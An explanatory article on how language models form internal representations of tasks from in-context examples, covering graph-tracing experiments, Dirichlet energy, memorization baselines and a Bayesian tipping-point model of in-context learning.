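# How language models form representations of new tasks from examples in their context

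## In-context learning and the states inside a language model

In-context learning happens when a language model gets better at a task by using examples or other text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The prompt is the text a user supplies. The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model predicts what comes next in any text. For example, if a user types a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, the model will usually translate it into French, even if the prompt never names the task.

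Researchers have measured in-context learning systematically since about 2020. Research on what happens inside a model as the examples accumulate is newer and more disputed. The evidence comes from hidden states, the vectors (ordered lists of numbers) that a model computes for each piece of text before producing its output. Examples in a prompt might only trigger copying or a skill that the model already had. They might also create a new structure in the hidden states that exists only for that prompt and that the output depends on.

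### From a prompt to a prediction

Most people would continue the prompt "hot cold tall short early late fast" with "slow". Nearly all large language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer uses a fixed series of steps to predict what comes next.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Google's programming guide *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token, so 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words. A table in the model's weights holds a vector for every token in its vocabulary. If each of the seven words here is one token, the computation starts with the seven matching vectors. At this point the vector for "fast" doesn't depend on the words around it, so it would be the same in a text about going without food.

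The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Primers • Gemma 4*, a technical introduction to one of Google's models, describes a layer as consisting of self-attention with several heads, a feed-forward network, residual connections and normalization, which keeps the numbers within a workable range.

Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. Each attention head computes three vectors from the hidden state at every position: a query, a key and a value. At position i the head compares its query with the key of each position j up to and including i, and converts the results into shares that add up to one:

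aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d), with m running from the first position to i

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then averages the value vectors according to these shares, so a position with a large share contributes most to the result. A head at "fast" might put most of its share on "cold", "short" and "late", and so bring in information about the kind of word that came second in each pair. Later positions are out of reach. The state at "hot" is therefore the same with or without the words that follow it, and only states further along can reflect the examples. (Some models, Gemma 4 among them, also restrict certain layers to a stretch of nearby positions.)

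The feed-forward network works on each position separately and transforms the vector there without any input from the others. Neither it nor the attention heads replace the vector that came in. They add to it. With normalization left out, a layer computes

h ← h + attention(h), and then h ← h + feed-forward(h)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its value at a given token after a given layer is that token's hidden state, or representation, at that layer. What an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

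To predict the eighth word, the model uses the final vector at the last position, which holds "fast". It compares this vector with a vector for each token in the vocabulary to score every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities. If the three pairs have led the model to predict opposites, "slow" gets a high probability and "quick" a low one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

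*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, 96 layers and hidden states of 12,288 numbers each. For a prompt of seven tokens, the model computes 672 hidden states, one per token per layer, or about 8.3 million numbers. It computes these afresh for each prompt, while its weights stay the same. Anything it gains from three pairs of opposites in a prompt must therefore be in the hidden states and the attention shares that follow from them.

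### Learning without a change of weights

When GPT-3 appeared, engineers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which changes the model's weights through further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-3's weights fixed and compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction in plain language, a one-shot prompt added one worked example, and a few-shot prompt included as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Textbooks such as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) have since adopted these categories, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as learning that occurs during inference, while the trained model runs.

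On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million weights, and found that the gap between results with no examples and results with a few often grew with model size. When the task was to remove random symbols from a word, the accuracy of the large models rose more steeply as examples were added. In 2020, GPT-3 still did poorly with a few examples on ANLI, a test of judging whether one statement follows from another, and on some tests of reading comprehension.

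These gains may have different causes. The TriviaQA examples are questions about other facts, so they cannot supply the answer to the new question. At most, they can show what kind of answer to give and make the model's stored knowledge easier to retrieve. But when GPT-3 correctly uses an invented word in a sentence after a single definition, the word's meaning can only have come from the prompt. Brown and colleagues chose the term "in-context learning" to cover both cases, and left open whether a model learns a task from scratch or recognizes one from its training. Later experiments tried to measure this distinction.

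"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes how a language model learns as two loops. In the outer loop, training on many texts slowly adjusts the weights, and the model learns a broad set of skills. The inner loop runs within a single prompt and adapts those skills to the task at hand. Only the inner loop is in-context learning, although it depends on the weights that the outer loop produced.

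### The context window

How many examples a prompt can hold depends on the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. The model's own output counts towards it. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, which is why its few-shot prompts stopped at around 100 examples. Google's engineers later went from 128,000 tokens to one million with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to ten million in internal research, as one of them recounts in Google's *What is a long context window?*

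By late 2026, the leading commercial models commonly had context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists one million for its recent Claude models and 200,000 for the rest, and Google lists 1,048,576 input tokens for the main Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the prompt can fill at most 922,000. Google estimates in *Long context* that a million tokens is about eight English novels of average length.

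Outside researchers can inspect hidden states freely only in models with public weights, and context window sizes vary more among these models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* gives a limit of 256,000 tokens for that family. Meta claims ten million for Llama 4 Scout, but *The million token models*, a 2026 commentary by aicentral, cites independent tests in which the model's recall weakened beyond one million.

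Long context windows made many-shot prompting possible, with hundreds or thousands of examples in one prompt. They can also hold other teaching material. Google put a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a dictionary and about 400 pairs of sentences in a Gemini model's prompt, and reports that the model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Kalamang is a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, so the model's training data can have contained very little of it.

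A model may not make good use of everything in its context window. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, which engineers call context rot. The MRCR v2 test measures how well a model finds particular pieces of information in a very long text. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window to Anthropic's flagship* reported February 2026 scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 18.5% for the smaller Sonnet 4.5 at a length of one million tokens. Newer models have since replaced both, but the gap between them shows why prompt length is a poor measure of how much the examples in a prompt contribute to the output.

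### A word that stands for a place

Researchers can test whether a model can form a new internal structure by giving a familiar word a role that it has nowhere else. Opposites and translation are not good tests of this, because training texts are full of both.

A prompt can be built from a four-by-four grid of squares, each labelled at random with an unrelated word. In this example, "apple" is in a corner, next to "car" and "sand". A person wanders from square to neighbouring square and writes down the word at each step: apple, car, bird, car, apple, sand, and so on. The prompt contains only this list and doesn't mention the grid. If the list stops at "apple", the valid next words are "car" and "sand" because their squares are next to it, whatever the words mean.

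A model could continue the list without any map, by finding an earlier occurrence of "apple" and repeating the word that came after it. It could also form a representation of "apple" in its hidden states as a place with certain neighbours, and derive the next word from that. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, ran an experiment of this kind and found that, as the walk gets longer, the hidden states of the words come to mirror the layout of the map. The output alone often can't show whether the model uses that layout to choose its next word or only copies, since both methods give "car" or "sand" after "apple".

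### How researchers read hidden states and intervene on them

A single hidden state for "apple" also reflects the word's position and the words just before it, so Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states at a chosen layer over its occurrences in the last 50 tokens. They then plotted these averages in two dimensions using principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The plot is easy to read, but it shows only two directions of variation, and hidden states have thousands of dimensions. For a more targeted test, researchers train a probe, a small and often linear model, to predict some property from the hidden state, such as the word's row in the map, and then check it on held-out cases.

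If the probe succeeds, the model's internal states contain the information, but the model may not use it to produce its output. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the model's internal computation and see how its predictions change.

Ablation means switching off part of the model, for instance by setting the output of one attention head to zero, and measuring how much the probability of the valid next words falls. Activation patching means replacing a hidden state in one run with the state from another, such as a run on a prompt where "apple" lies elsewhere on the map, and checking whether the prediction changes to fit that other map. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states to push the output in a particular direction.

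For the map, a natural steering vector is the average state for "bird" minus the average state for "apple". If researchers added it at "apple" and the model then predicted the neighbours of "bird", the model could be using a map or only copying from the list. The average state for "bird" contains the word's identity as well as its place on the map, so a model that only copied could also shift towards the words that had followed "bird" earlier in the prompt.

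## How hidden states come to mirror a graph shown only in the prompt

The experiment with words on a grid grew out of conceptual role semantics, a theory of meaning set out by the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Ned Block. In this theory, a word's meaning depends on its role in a person's thinking, that is, what the person infers from it and how it connects to other concepts. If a company names a new product "strawberry", the word takes on a second role, and so a second meaning. Park and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's hidden states for a familiar word would change to fit a role given only in the prompt.

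In their task, a word's new meaning is just the set of words next to it on a map. Because the researchers draw the map themselves, they know in advance what the hidden states should look like if the model has learned it. The workshop paper *Structured In-Context Task Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024) first reported the finding, for grids and rings.

### The graph-tracing task

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge connects two nodes, which are called neighbours. In Park and colleagues' graph tracing task, each node is a randomly placed word, and the model has to predict a neighbour of the last word in the prompt.

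Their main graph is the four-by-four grid. Its 16 words are apple, bird, car, egg, house, milk, plane, opera, box, sand, sun, mango, rock, math, code and phone. Each word and the space before it form one token. The grid's 24 edges run horizontally and vertically but not diagonally, so a word has two neighbours in a corner, three along a side and four in the middle. The prompt is a random walk in which each step goes to any of the current word's neighbours with equal probability.

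They also used a ring of ten nodes and a hexagonal lattice of 30 nodes, which looks like a honeycomb. The words on the ring are fruit and vegetables, such as fig, onion and carrot. For the ring, the program lists randomly chosen pairs of neighbours one after another instead of walking along the graph, so the model can predict only the second word of each pair.

Any two consecutive words in a walk are connected by an edge. A walk of 1,400 tokens on the grid crosses each edge about 58 times on average, and a walk of 200 tokens about eight times. Most of the grid's edges therefore appear early in the prompt, and a person could use them to draw the grid by hand.

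Most of the results come from Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta with eight billion weights, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Park and colleagues repeated the tests on Llama-3.2-1B, on a version of the 8B model that Meta trained to follow instructions, and on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. All five models have public weights and are small compared with the commercial models of 2026.

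### From hidden states to a picture

Each average state that the researchers plot is computed from only a few hidden states. With 16 words and a window of 50 tokens, a word appears about three times on average in a single walk. A corner word appears only about twice, because a long walk visits each word in proportion to its number of neighbours. Some windows miss a word altogether, so Park and colleagues ran as many walks as the graph had nodes, each from a different starting word, to ensure that every word had at least one hidden state to average.

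For the grid, this gives 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers at each layer. Each word's coordinates in the plot are its vector's projections onto the first two principal components of these 16 vectors.

The calculation uses only the hidden states, not the graph itself, so any grid that appears comes from those states. Researchers draw the lines between neighbours afterwards.

The blogger jackransome repeated the experiment in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* and objected to the fixed window because the number of states averaged varies from word to word. The blogger instead averaged the states from each word's last four occurrences and left out words that had not appeared yet. The same grid emerged, and the pictures were more stable, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the 50-token window.

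### What the pictures show

Park and colleagues plotted the hidden states for the grid's 16 words at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B after 200, 400 and 1,400 tokens. As the context grows, the points move into the arrangement of the grid, with each word near its neighbours. The words were placed on the grid at random, so their ordinary meanings don't explain this arrangement.

The layout also changes from layer to layer. At layer 6, the ring pictures show apple and orange close together, as one might expect of two fruits. At layer 26 they are almost opposite each other, as they are on the prompt's ring, and the gap is clearer after 400 tokens than after 100. The map of the grid is also clearest in the deeper layers. This fits how transformers work, since attention in each further layer can add more information from the prompt to a word's usual meaning. That usual meaning can be harder to displace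 when the words already have a strong order. With the days of the week, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary weekly cycle, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

The grid in the pictures is wide in the middle and narrow towards the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to how often the walk visits each word. In 1,400 tokens, it reaches each of the four middle words about 117 times and each corner word about 58 times. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, argue that there is a more basic cause. In their account, attention averages over earlier words, and words that occur more often carry more weight in the average. The layers then work on a version of the graph in which edges between frequently visited words are stronger, so its flat drawing is slightly bent. Those weights also come from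 visit frequencies, so both accounts give frequency a role but differ on how it distorts the grid.

The other four models gave similar pictures. In Llama-3.2-1B, the ring appeared in the second and third principal components, so a plot of only the first two would have missed it. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reproduced the grid on Llama-3.1-8B with the same 16 words, and Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found the effect in newer Gemma models and in OLMo-2. jackransome also recovered graphs of other shapes, one of which looked like a three-dimensional object flattened into two dimensions. Few people dispute that the pictures are real, but there is disagreement about what produces them and whether the model needs the structure they show.

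*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes a harder version of the task. The walk runs over a hidden four-by-four lattice in which each node has four possible words. Each time the walk reaches a node, the model sees only one of that node's words, chosen at random, so one edge can appear as any of 16 word pairs in each direction. The model scored words from neighbouring nodes higher than words from other nodes, and the gap was wider after contexts of up to 2,048 tokens than after 64. The experimenters also inserted word pairs that had not occurred before. A record of which word followed which would not contain these pairs, so they tested whether the model could infer them from the lattice. They concluded that the model had learned the lattice itself.

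### Rule-following accuracy

To measure how well the model predicts, Park and colleagues add up the probabilities that it gives to all valid next words. If wₜ is the word at position t, the rule-following accuracy at that point is

accₜ = Σ p(w | w₁, …, wₜ), with w running over the neighbours of wₜ

For example, in a graph with four words in a row (apple, car, bird, water), a walk at "car" can move next to "apple" or "bird". If a model gives those two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, its accuracy is their sum, 0.8. On the four-by-four grid, a model that spread its probability equally over the 16 words would score 3/16, or about 0.19, on average. In Arditi's reproduction, Llama-3.1-8B reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens.

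A model can score highly without having learned all of a word's neighbours. If it puts all its probability on "apple" after "car", it scores a perfect 1, even though a real walk would go to "bird" half the time. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure on a related task, in which models predict the next symbol in strings from an invented formal language. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from an equal split over all legal continuations, using the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). A perfect model would have a distance of 0, while one that puts all its probability on "apple" would have a distance of 0.5. Rule-following accuracy is better suited to showing when a model begins to follow the graph than to showing how much of the graph it has learned.

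### Dirichlet energy

A picture can't be compared across hundreds of context lengths by eye, so Park and colleagues also needed a number for how well the hidden states match the graph. They used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the average states of neighbouring words:

E = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average hidden state of word i at some layer. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 if they aren't, so pairs without an edge add nothing to the sum. The squared distance ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two vectors. Each edge counts twice because the sum runs over i and j separately.

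Suppose the graph is a path of three nodes, a–b–c, and each hidden state is a single number. If a, b and c sit at positions 0, 1 and 2, each edge has length 1, and the energy is 2 × (1² + 1²) = 4. If they sit at 0, 2 and 1, the edges have lengths 2 and 1, and the energy rises to 2 × (2² + 1²) = 10. Both arrangements use the same three positions, but only the first follows the order of the path.

The raw energy has a weakness. Halving every position divides it by four, although the layout hasn't changed. Lepori and colleagues remove this effect by dividing by the same sum over all pairs of words, with or without an edge:

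E / Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

For the path, the sum over all ordered pairs is 2 × (1² + 1² + 2²) = 12 in both layouts, so the normalized energies are 4/12, or 0.33, and 10/12, or 0.83.

If the nodes were placed at random, these values would on average equal the share of all pairs that are neighbours. That is 0.67 for the three nodes when they take positions 0, 1 and 2 in random order, and 0.20 for the four-by-four grid, where 24 of 120 pairs are neighbours. A perfectly regular flat grid would give about 0.04. Even a good map in real hidden states stays well above that, because the states also carry information about each word that is unrelated to its place on the grid.

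### The zero-energy solution and distance correlation

Dirichlet energy is zero when every word has the same hidden state, but then the words can't be told apart. On a connected graph, this is the only way to reach zero, because each node must have the same state as its neighbours, and they must have the same state as theirs. A fall in energy could therefore mean either that the model is forming a map of the graph or that its hidden states are collapsing into one point.

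Park and colleagues give several reasons to rule out a collapse. The words remain separate in the pictures, the model predicts valid neighbours with high accuracy, and the energy never reaches zero. They also repeated the measurement after standardizing the states by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Identical states have a standard deviation of zero, so the division would make their energy infinite instead of zero. The standardized curves were noisier, especially for the rings, but had a similar shape. Yang and colleagues found that while the overall energy fell from layer to layer, the energy along the directions that vary most smoothly across the graph rose. Those directions hold the broad layout of the map, which would be lost if the total energy fell to zero.

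Dirichlet energy looks mostly at neighbours. To check whether distant words are also far apart in the hidden states, Lepori and colleagues use a second measure, distance correlation:

DC = corr(‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖, dᵢⱼ), taken over pairs of words

In this formula, dᵢⱼ is the distance between words i and j on the graph. On a grid it is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from one to the other. A value of 1 means that distances between hidden states rise in exact proportion to distances on the graph, apart from a constant. (Statisticians also use the name "distance correlation" for a different quantity.) In the path example, a and c are two steps apart and the other two pairs one step apart, which gives these values:

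| Positions of a, b and c | Energy | Normalized energy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 10 | 0.83 | −0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

A good map has low normalized energy and high distance correlation. Shrinking the map changes neither value, and collapsing it to a single point makes both undefined, so a collapsed map can't be mistaken for a good one.

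### Energy falls before accuracy rises

Park and colleagues tracked both measures in Llama-3.1-8B as its context grew from one token to more than 1,000. On the grid, the ring and the hexagonal lattice, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the accuracy began to rise quickly. The other four models showed the same order. The amount of context this takes depends on the size of the graph.

Park and colleagues inferred from this order that the model learns the structure of the data before it can make valid predictions. They also claimed that the model does well at the task because its hidden states reorganize. They suggested that the model performs something like an optimization as it reads, searching for a low-energy arrangement.

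The timing supports the first inference better than the claim about cause. If the model used the map to choose the next word, the map would have to appear first, and it does. But some other process inside the model could produce both the map and the choice of word, affecting the hidden states sooner than the output. Arditi proposes such a process, in which attention heads copy information from one word to the next and the map is a by-product.

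Another difficulty is that the energy reaches its minimum before most of the gain in accuracy occurs. A closer match between the states and the graph, at least by this measure, can't explain the later gain. The model may need more context to use a map it already has, or its predictions may improve because the prompt contains more examples to copy, and the energy and accuracy curves would look the same in either case.

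The energy curve is also less reliable at the very start, because with fewer than 50 tokens of context, each average covers fewer hidden states, and chance differences between them push the averages apart. With more occurrences, the averages vary less by chance, which could lower the energy even if the individual states didn't change. Park and colleagues also ran a preliminary intervention in which they changed the first two components of a word's state. These components had some effect on the predictions but didn't fully account for them.

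### The same design with people

Neuroscientists had already used a very similar design on people. Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017), in *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, assigned 12 pictures of objects to the nodes of a graph and showed them to 23 volunteers in the order of random walks on the graph. Each volunteer saw a sequence of about 1,600 pictures, close to the 1,400 words of a long prompt, and pressed one of two buttons depending on which way round each object was. Nobody told the volunteers about the graph, and afterwards none of them reported noticing any structure.

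The next day, Garvert and colleagues scanned the volunteers' brains while seven of the objects appeared in random order. The analysis relied on adaptation, the tendency of a brain region to respond more weakly to a picture if it has just responded to one that it represents in a similar way. In the entorhinal cortex, a region that also helps people and animals find their way through physical space, the response to an object grew with the number of edges between it and the previous object. The researchers then treated these responses as distances and drew the flat map that fit them best. The map resembled the graph, and distances on the two had a correlation of 0.65.

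The number of edges between two objects predicted the brain signal better than the time that had passed between them during training. A separate group of 26 people given the same training pressed their buttons more slowly when the preceding object was further away on the graph. The distance measure that best predicted their response times included all the paths between two objects and gave long paths less weight. *Action information is integrated into entorhinal representations of conceptual space*, a 2026 article, cites four studies in which hippocampal representations reflected distances of this kind.

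Park and colleagues call the human results very similar to their own, but the two experiments presented items in different orders. The volunteers learned the graph on one day and were scanned the next, when the objects appeared in random order, so the preceding object was often not a neighbour. The model's hidden states came from the walk itself, in which the preceding word is always a neighbour. If a hidden state contains any trace of the word before it, averaging will draw neighbours together in the picture even if the model has formed no map. To match the human experiment more closely, researchers could present the words in random order after the walk and test whether their hidden states still reflect the grid.

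## How much context the model needs before its predictions improve

In graph tracing, Llama-3.1-8B's predictions improve slowly at first and then much faster as the context grows. The prompt is informative from the start, because every step of a walk shows a valid pair of neighbours. Researchers have suggested that the faster improvement may begin once the model has seen enough repetitions to copy from, enough edges to connect the graph, or enough evidence to outweigh what it learned in training.

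### The two-phase curve

Park and colleagues plotted rule-following accuracy against context length for a ring of 50 nodes and a square grid of 25. Their horizontal axis is logarithmic, so the distance from 10 to 20 tokens is the same as from 500 to 1,000. On this axis, accuracy rises slowly over a long range and then steeply. To find where the slope changes, they used a piecewise linear fit, which approximates the data with connected straight segments. The transition point is the context length where the gentle segment meets the steep one.

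They repeated this for m-by-m grids of different sizes, and also tested larger and smaller rings and hexagonal lattices. Accuracy rose in two phases on all of them. The transition point T came later on larger grids and followed a power law:

T = c · mᵝ

Here c and β are constants. If β were 2, doubling the side of a grid would multiply the context needed by four, whatever the original size. Since an m-by-m grid has m² nodes, T also follows a power law in the number of nodes, with exponent β/2.

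### What memorization alone would score

The simplest explanation is that the model remembers which word followed which and repeats it. Park and colleagues used a memorization baseline to calculate how well such a model would do. The baseline scores 1 if the current word has already appeared in the context and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that each of the l words in the context is an independent draw from n equally likely nodes. One draw misses a given node with probability (n − 1)/n, and all l draws miss it with that probability raised to the power l. The chance that the node has appeared at least once is therefore

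p₁ = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

A second baseline requires two appearances, so it subtracts the chance of exactly one. That single appearance can fall at any of the l positions, and the other l − 1 draws must all miss:

p₂ = p₁ − l · (1/n) · ((n − 1)/n)ˡ⁻¹

With 25 nodes and 50 tokens, the chance that a given node never appears is (24/25)⁵⁰, or about 0.13, so p₁, the chance that it appears at least once, is about 0.87. The chance that it appears exactly once is 50 × 1/25 × (24/25)⁴⁹, or about 0.27, so p₂, the chance that it appears at least twice, is about 0.60.

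Neither baseline matched the model's curve on the 50-node ring or the 25-node grid. On hexagonal lattices of 48, 70, 126 and 286 nodes, the model generally did worse than both baselines. Park and colleagues suggest that a different process may be involved on these lattices.

These mismatches rule out a model that copies perfectly after one or two sightings, but not one that learns to copy gradually. A model that gave a remembered neighbour a little more probability each time the pair recurred would score below both baselines, as Llama does on the hexagonal lattices.

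The power law doesn't rule out copying either. For large n, p₁ is close to 1 − exp(−l/n), which depends only on the ratio of tokens (l) to nodes (n). Doubling the side length m quadruples the number of nodes, so reaching the same p₁ would take four times as many tokens. Pure memorization therefore also produces a power law, with an exponent of 2 in m, and only the size of the exponent could be evidence against copying.

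### Real walks are not independent draws

The draws in a random walk are neither uniform nor independent. The walk visits inner nodes more often than corners, but this hardly matters, because accounting for the uneven frequencies in the calculation for 50 tokens on the 25-node grid still gives about 0.87.

The second, larger difference is that a walk often steps straight back to the word it has just left. On this grid, the current word is the same as the word two places earlier 31% of the time, whereas the formula gives only an 8% chance that it appeared anywhere in the previous two places. Over a long walk, the average gap between a word and its previous appearance is 25 steps, the same as for uniform draws, so a walk with more very short gaps must also have more long ones. A baseline computed from real walks would therefore start above the formula and fall below it at some greater length.

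The baseline has a different problem in the ring task, because it overestimates how well a model would do by copying whatever followed a word earlier in the prompt. The prompt lists random pairs, so a neighbour reliably follows a word only when that word comes first in its pair. After 100 tokens on a ring of 50 nodes, the formula gives p₁ as 0.87, but the chance that a given word has come first in an earlier pair is only about 0.64.

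The baselines also don't account for an easy shortcut on the grid. Edges work in both directions, so the word before the current one is always a valid next word. A model that always predicted returning to the previous word would have perfect rule-following accuracy from the second word of the walk, without remembering any other edge. Llama's low early accuracy shows that it doesn't start out using this shortcut, but it could learn it from the many backward steps in the prompt, which could explain some of the later rise in accuracy.

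Kapl and colleagues avoid the sampling assumption in their version of graph tracing, which uses grids of nine and 16 words. They place the words afresh in each of 200 trials. They generate the actual walks and check, at each position, whether the walk has already left the current word at least once, or at least twice. Their copying reference is the share of positions that pass. They interpret it as showing when copying an earlier step becomes possible, not as an upper limit on what a model can learn about the graph.

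### The percolation hypothesis

Park and colleagues propose another explanation for the break, based on bond percolation theory, which describes how clusters form as edges are gradually added to unconnected nodes. At first the edges form only small clusters, but a large connected cluster emerges around a critical share of edges. Physicists call this a second-order transition because the large cluster starts growing suddenly, but without a jump in size.

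The connection to hidden states comes from Dirichlet energy. Suppose the model has inferred only two edges, a–b and c–d. If a and b are at 1 and c and d are at −1, the energy is zero because neighbours coincide. A plot of these states would show two clusters of words but not the layout of the graph. Once the model infers the edge b–c, the same arrangement has an energy of 2 × 2² = 8. The lowest-energy arrangement with the same overall spread now puts the four words in order along a line. Park and colleagues therefore argue that a map becomes visible when the model has inferred a large connected part of the graph.

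They themselves call the analogy loose. Their graphs are small, which probably distorts any transition of this kind. They would need graphs that differ in size by a factor of at least 100 to check whether the transition point moves as percolation theory predicts.

The grid task also fits the theory badly, because a random walk doesn't produce separate clusters. Each step starts where the last one ended, so the edges shown in the prompt always form one connected piece. Separate clusters could exist only if the model needed an edge to appear several times before representing it. That is possible, since the model's map of the four-by-four grid is still forming after the walk has crossed each edge several times.

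Ring prompts show edges in random order. But a ring splits in two if any two edges are missing, so a ring of 50 nodes becomes connected only when the prompt has shown 49 of its 50 edges. With random pairs, this takes about 350 tokens on average. On a very large square grid, a large cluster emerges when about half of the edges are present. If percolation explained the break, accuracy should start to rise at a much larger share of edges on rings than on grids. Comparing the two would test the hypothesis without very large graphs.

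### A formula for the tipping point

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) explains why predictions improve slowly at first and then quickly. In this account, the model weighs its usual behaviour against a new one shown in the prompt. "Belief" here means the probability p that the model gives to the new behaviour.

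The formula is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds are 0 when p is 0.5 and negative when the new behaviour is the less likely one. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after reading some examples equal the starting log-odds plus the evidence from the examples.

If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. But earlier studies had found that a model's prediction error falls as a power law in the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the nth example add an amount proportional to 1/nᵅ, where α is between 0 and 1, so that later examples add less. The sum over N examples is roughly proportional to N¹⁻ᵅ, which gives

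log(p/(1 − p)) = b + γN¹⁻ᵅ

Here b is the starting log-odds and γ sets the strength of the evidence. Converting back to probabilities gives an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + γN¹⁻ᵅ)))

The tipping point N* is the number of examples at which p reaches 0.5. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

For example, if b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are −6 + √N and the tipping point is 6² = 36 examples.

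| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.98 |

Raising the starting point b from −6 to −4 lowers the tipping point from 36 examples to 16. Bigelow and colleagues produced such shifts with steering vectors. A vector of strength m adds a·m to the log-odds, where a is a constant, so it changes the starting point but not the evidence term.

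They tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers given by a persona, such as a psychopath or someone who believes that life has no meaning. They fitted a, b, γ and α to the model's average probabilities and then predicted the results for steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for probabilities, averaged over five personas, and 0.97 for tipping points. On two other models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the correlations for tipping points were 0.91 and 0.97.

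The larger Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, and the formula fitted it equally well, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and measured probabilities. When the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences had swapped meanings, the model needed many more examples, but the correlation was still 0.96. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to show.

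These are good fits, but the tests held out steering strengths, not context lengths. The formula was fitted to data from both sides of the tipping point at other strengths, so the results don't show that anyone could forecast a tipping point from the first few examples alone. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than single prompts, and it fails under strong steering, when the model's answers drift towards an even split between yes and no.

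Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, fitted the formula to graph tracing. Rule-following accuracy starts above 0 and may level off below 1, so they added a starting level p₀ and a final level q:

accuracy = p₀ + (q − p₀) / (1 + exp(−(b + γN¹⁻ᵅ)))

N is now the number of tokens, and the tipping point is the context length at which accuracy is halfway between the two levels. When they mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring in one prompt, the grid's tipping point came later as the ring's share grew. A model that only copied would also need a longer prompt, because a larger share for the ring leaves fewer grid steps in a prompt of the same length. This weakens their argument that copying can't explain the delay. In one of their fits, the baseline log-odds reached −15, the lowest value they allowed, so that fit's parameters are less reliable.

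### Whether the improvement is sudden

Park and colleagues describe the improvement as sudden and, in places, as discontinuous. Their piecewise linear fit shows only a change in slope, and such a fit produces a breakpoint for any curve that bends, even a smooth one.

The logarithmic axis alone can also make improvement look slow at first. The memorization baseline p₁ has no threshold, and each further token adds less than the one before. For 25 nodes, going from one token to two adds 0.04, and going from 16 to 32 adds 0.25. Both steps take up the same width on a logarithmic axis, so the curve seems to start slowly and then speed up, even though it is steepest at the beginning on a linear axis.

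The sigmoid in the table, by contrast, keeps its slow start on an ordinary axis, although the change in rate is modest. The first 16 examples add about 0.007 each to the probability, and the next 20 add about 0.019 each. The slow start disappears on the log-odds scale, where the first example adds 1 and the 36th adds only 0.08. The evidence therefore accumulates fastest at the beginning, while the probability is still rising slowly.

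Scoring only the model's most probable next word would make the change look sharper. If the choice is between one valid and one invalid word, raising the valid word's probability from 0.45 to 0.55 turns a wrong answer into a right one. Averaging over many walks can make the change look smoother, because the average would rise gradually even if accuracy jumped at a different point in each walk. The published curves therefore don't show whether the model changes abruptly within a single prompt. The finding that larger graphs need more context depends much less on these choices.

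### Duplicated and repeated layers

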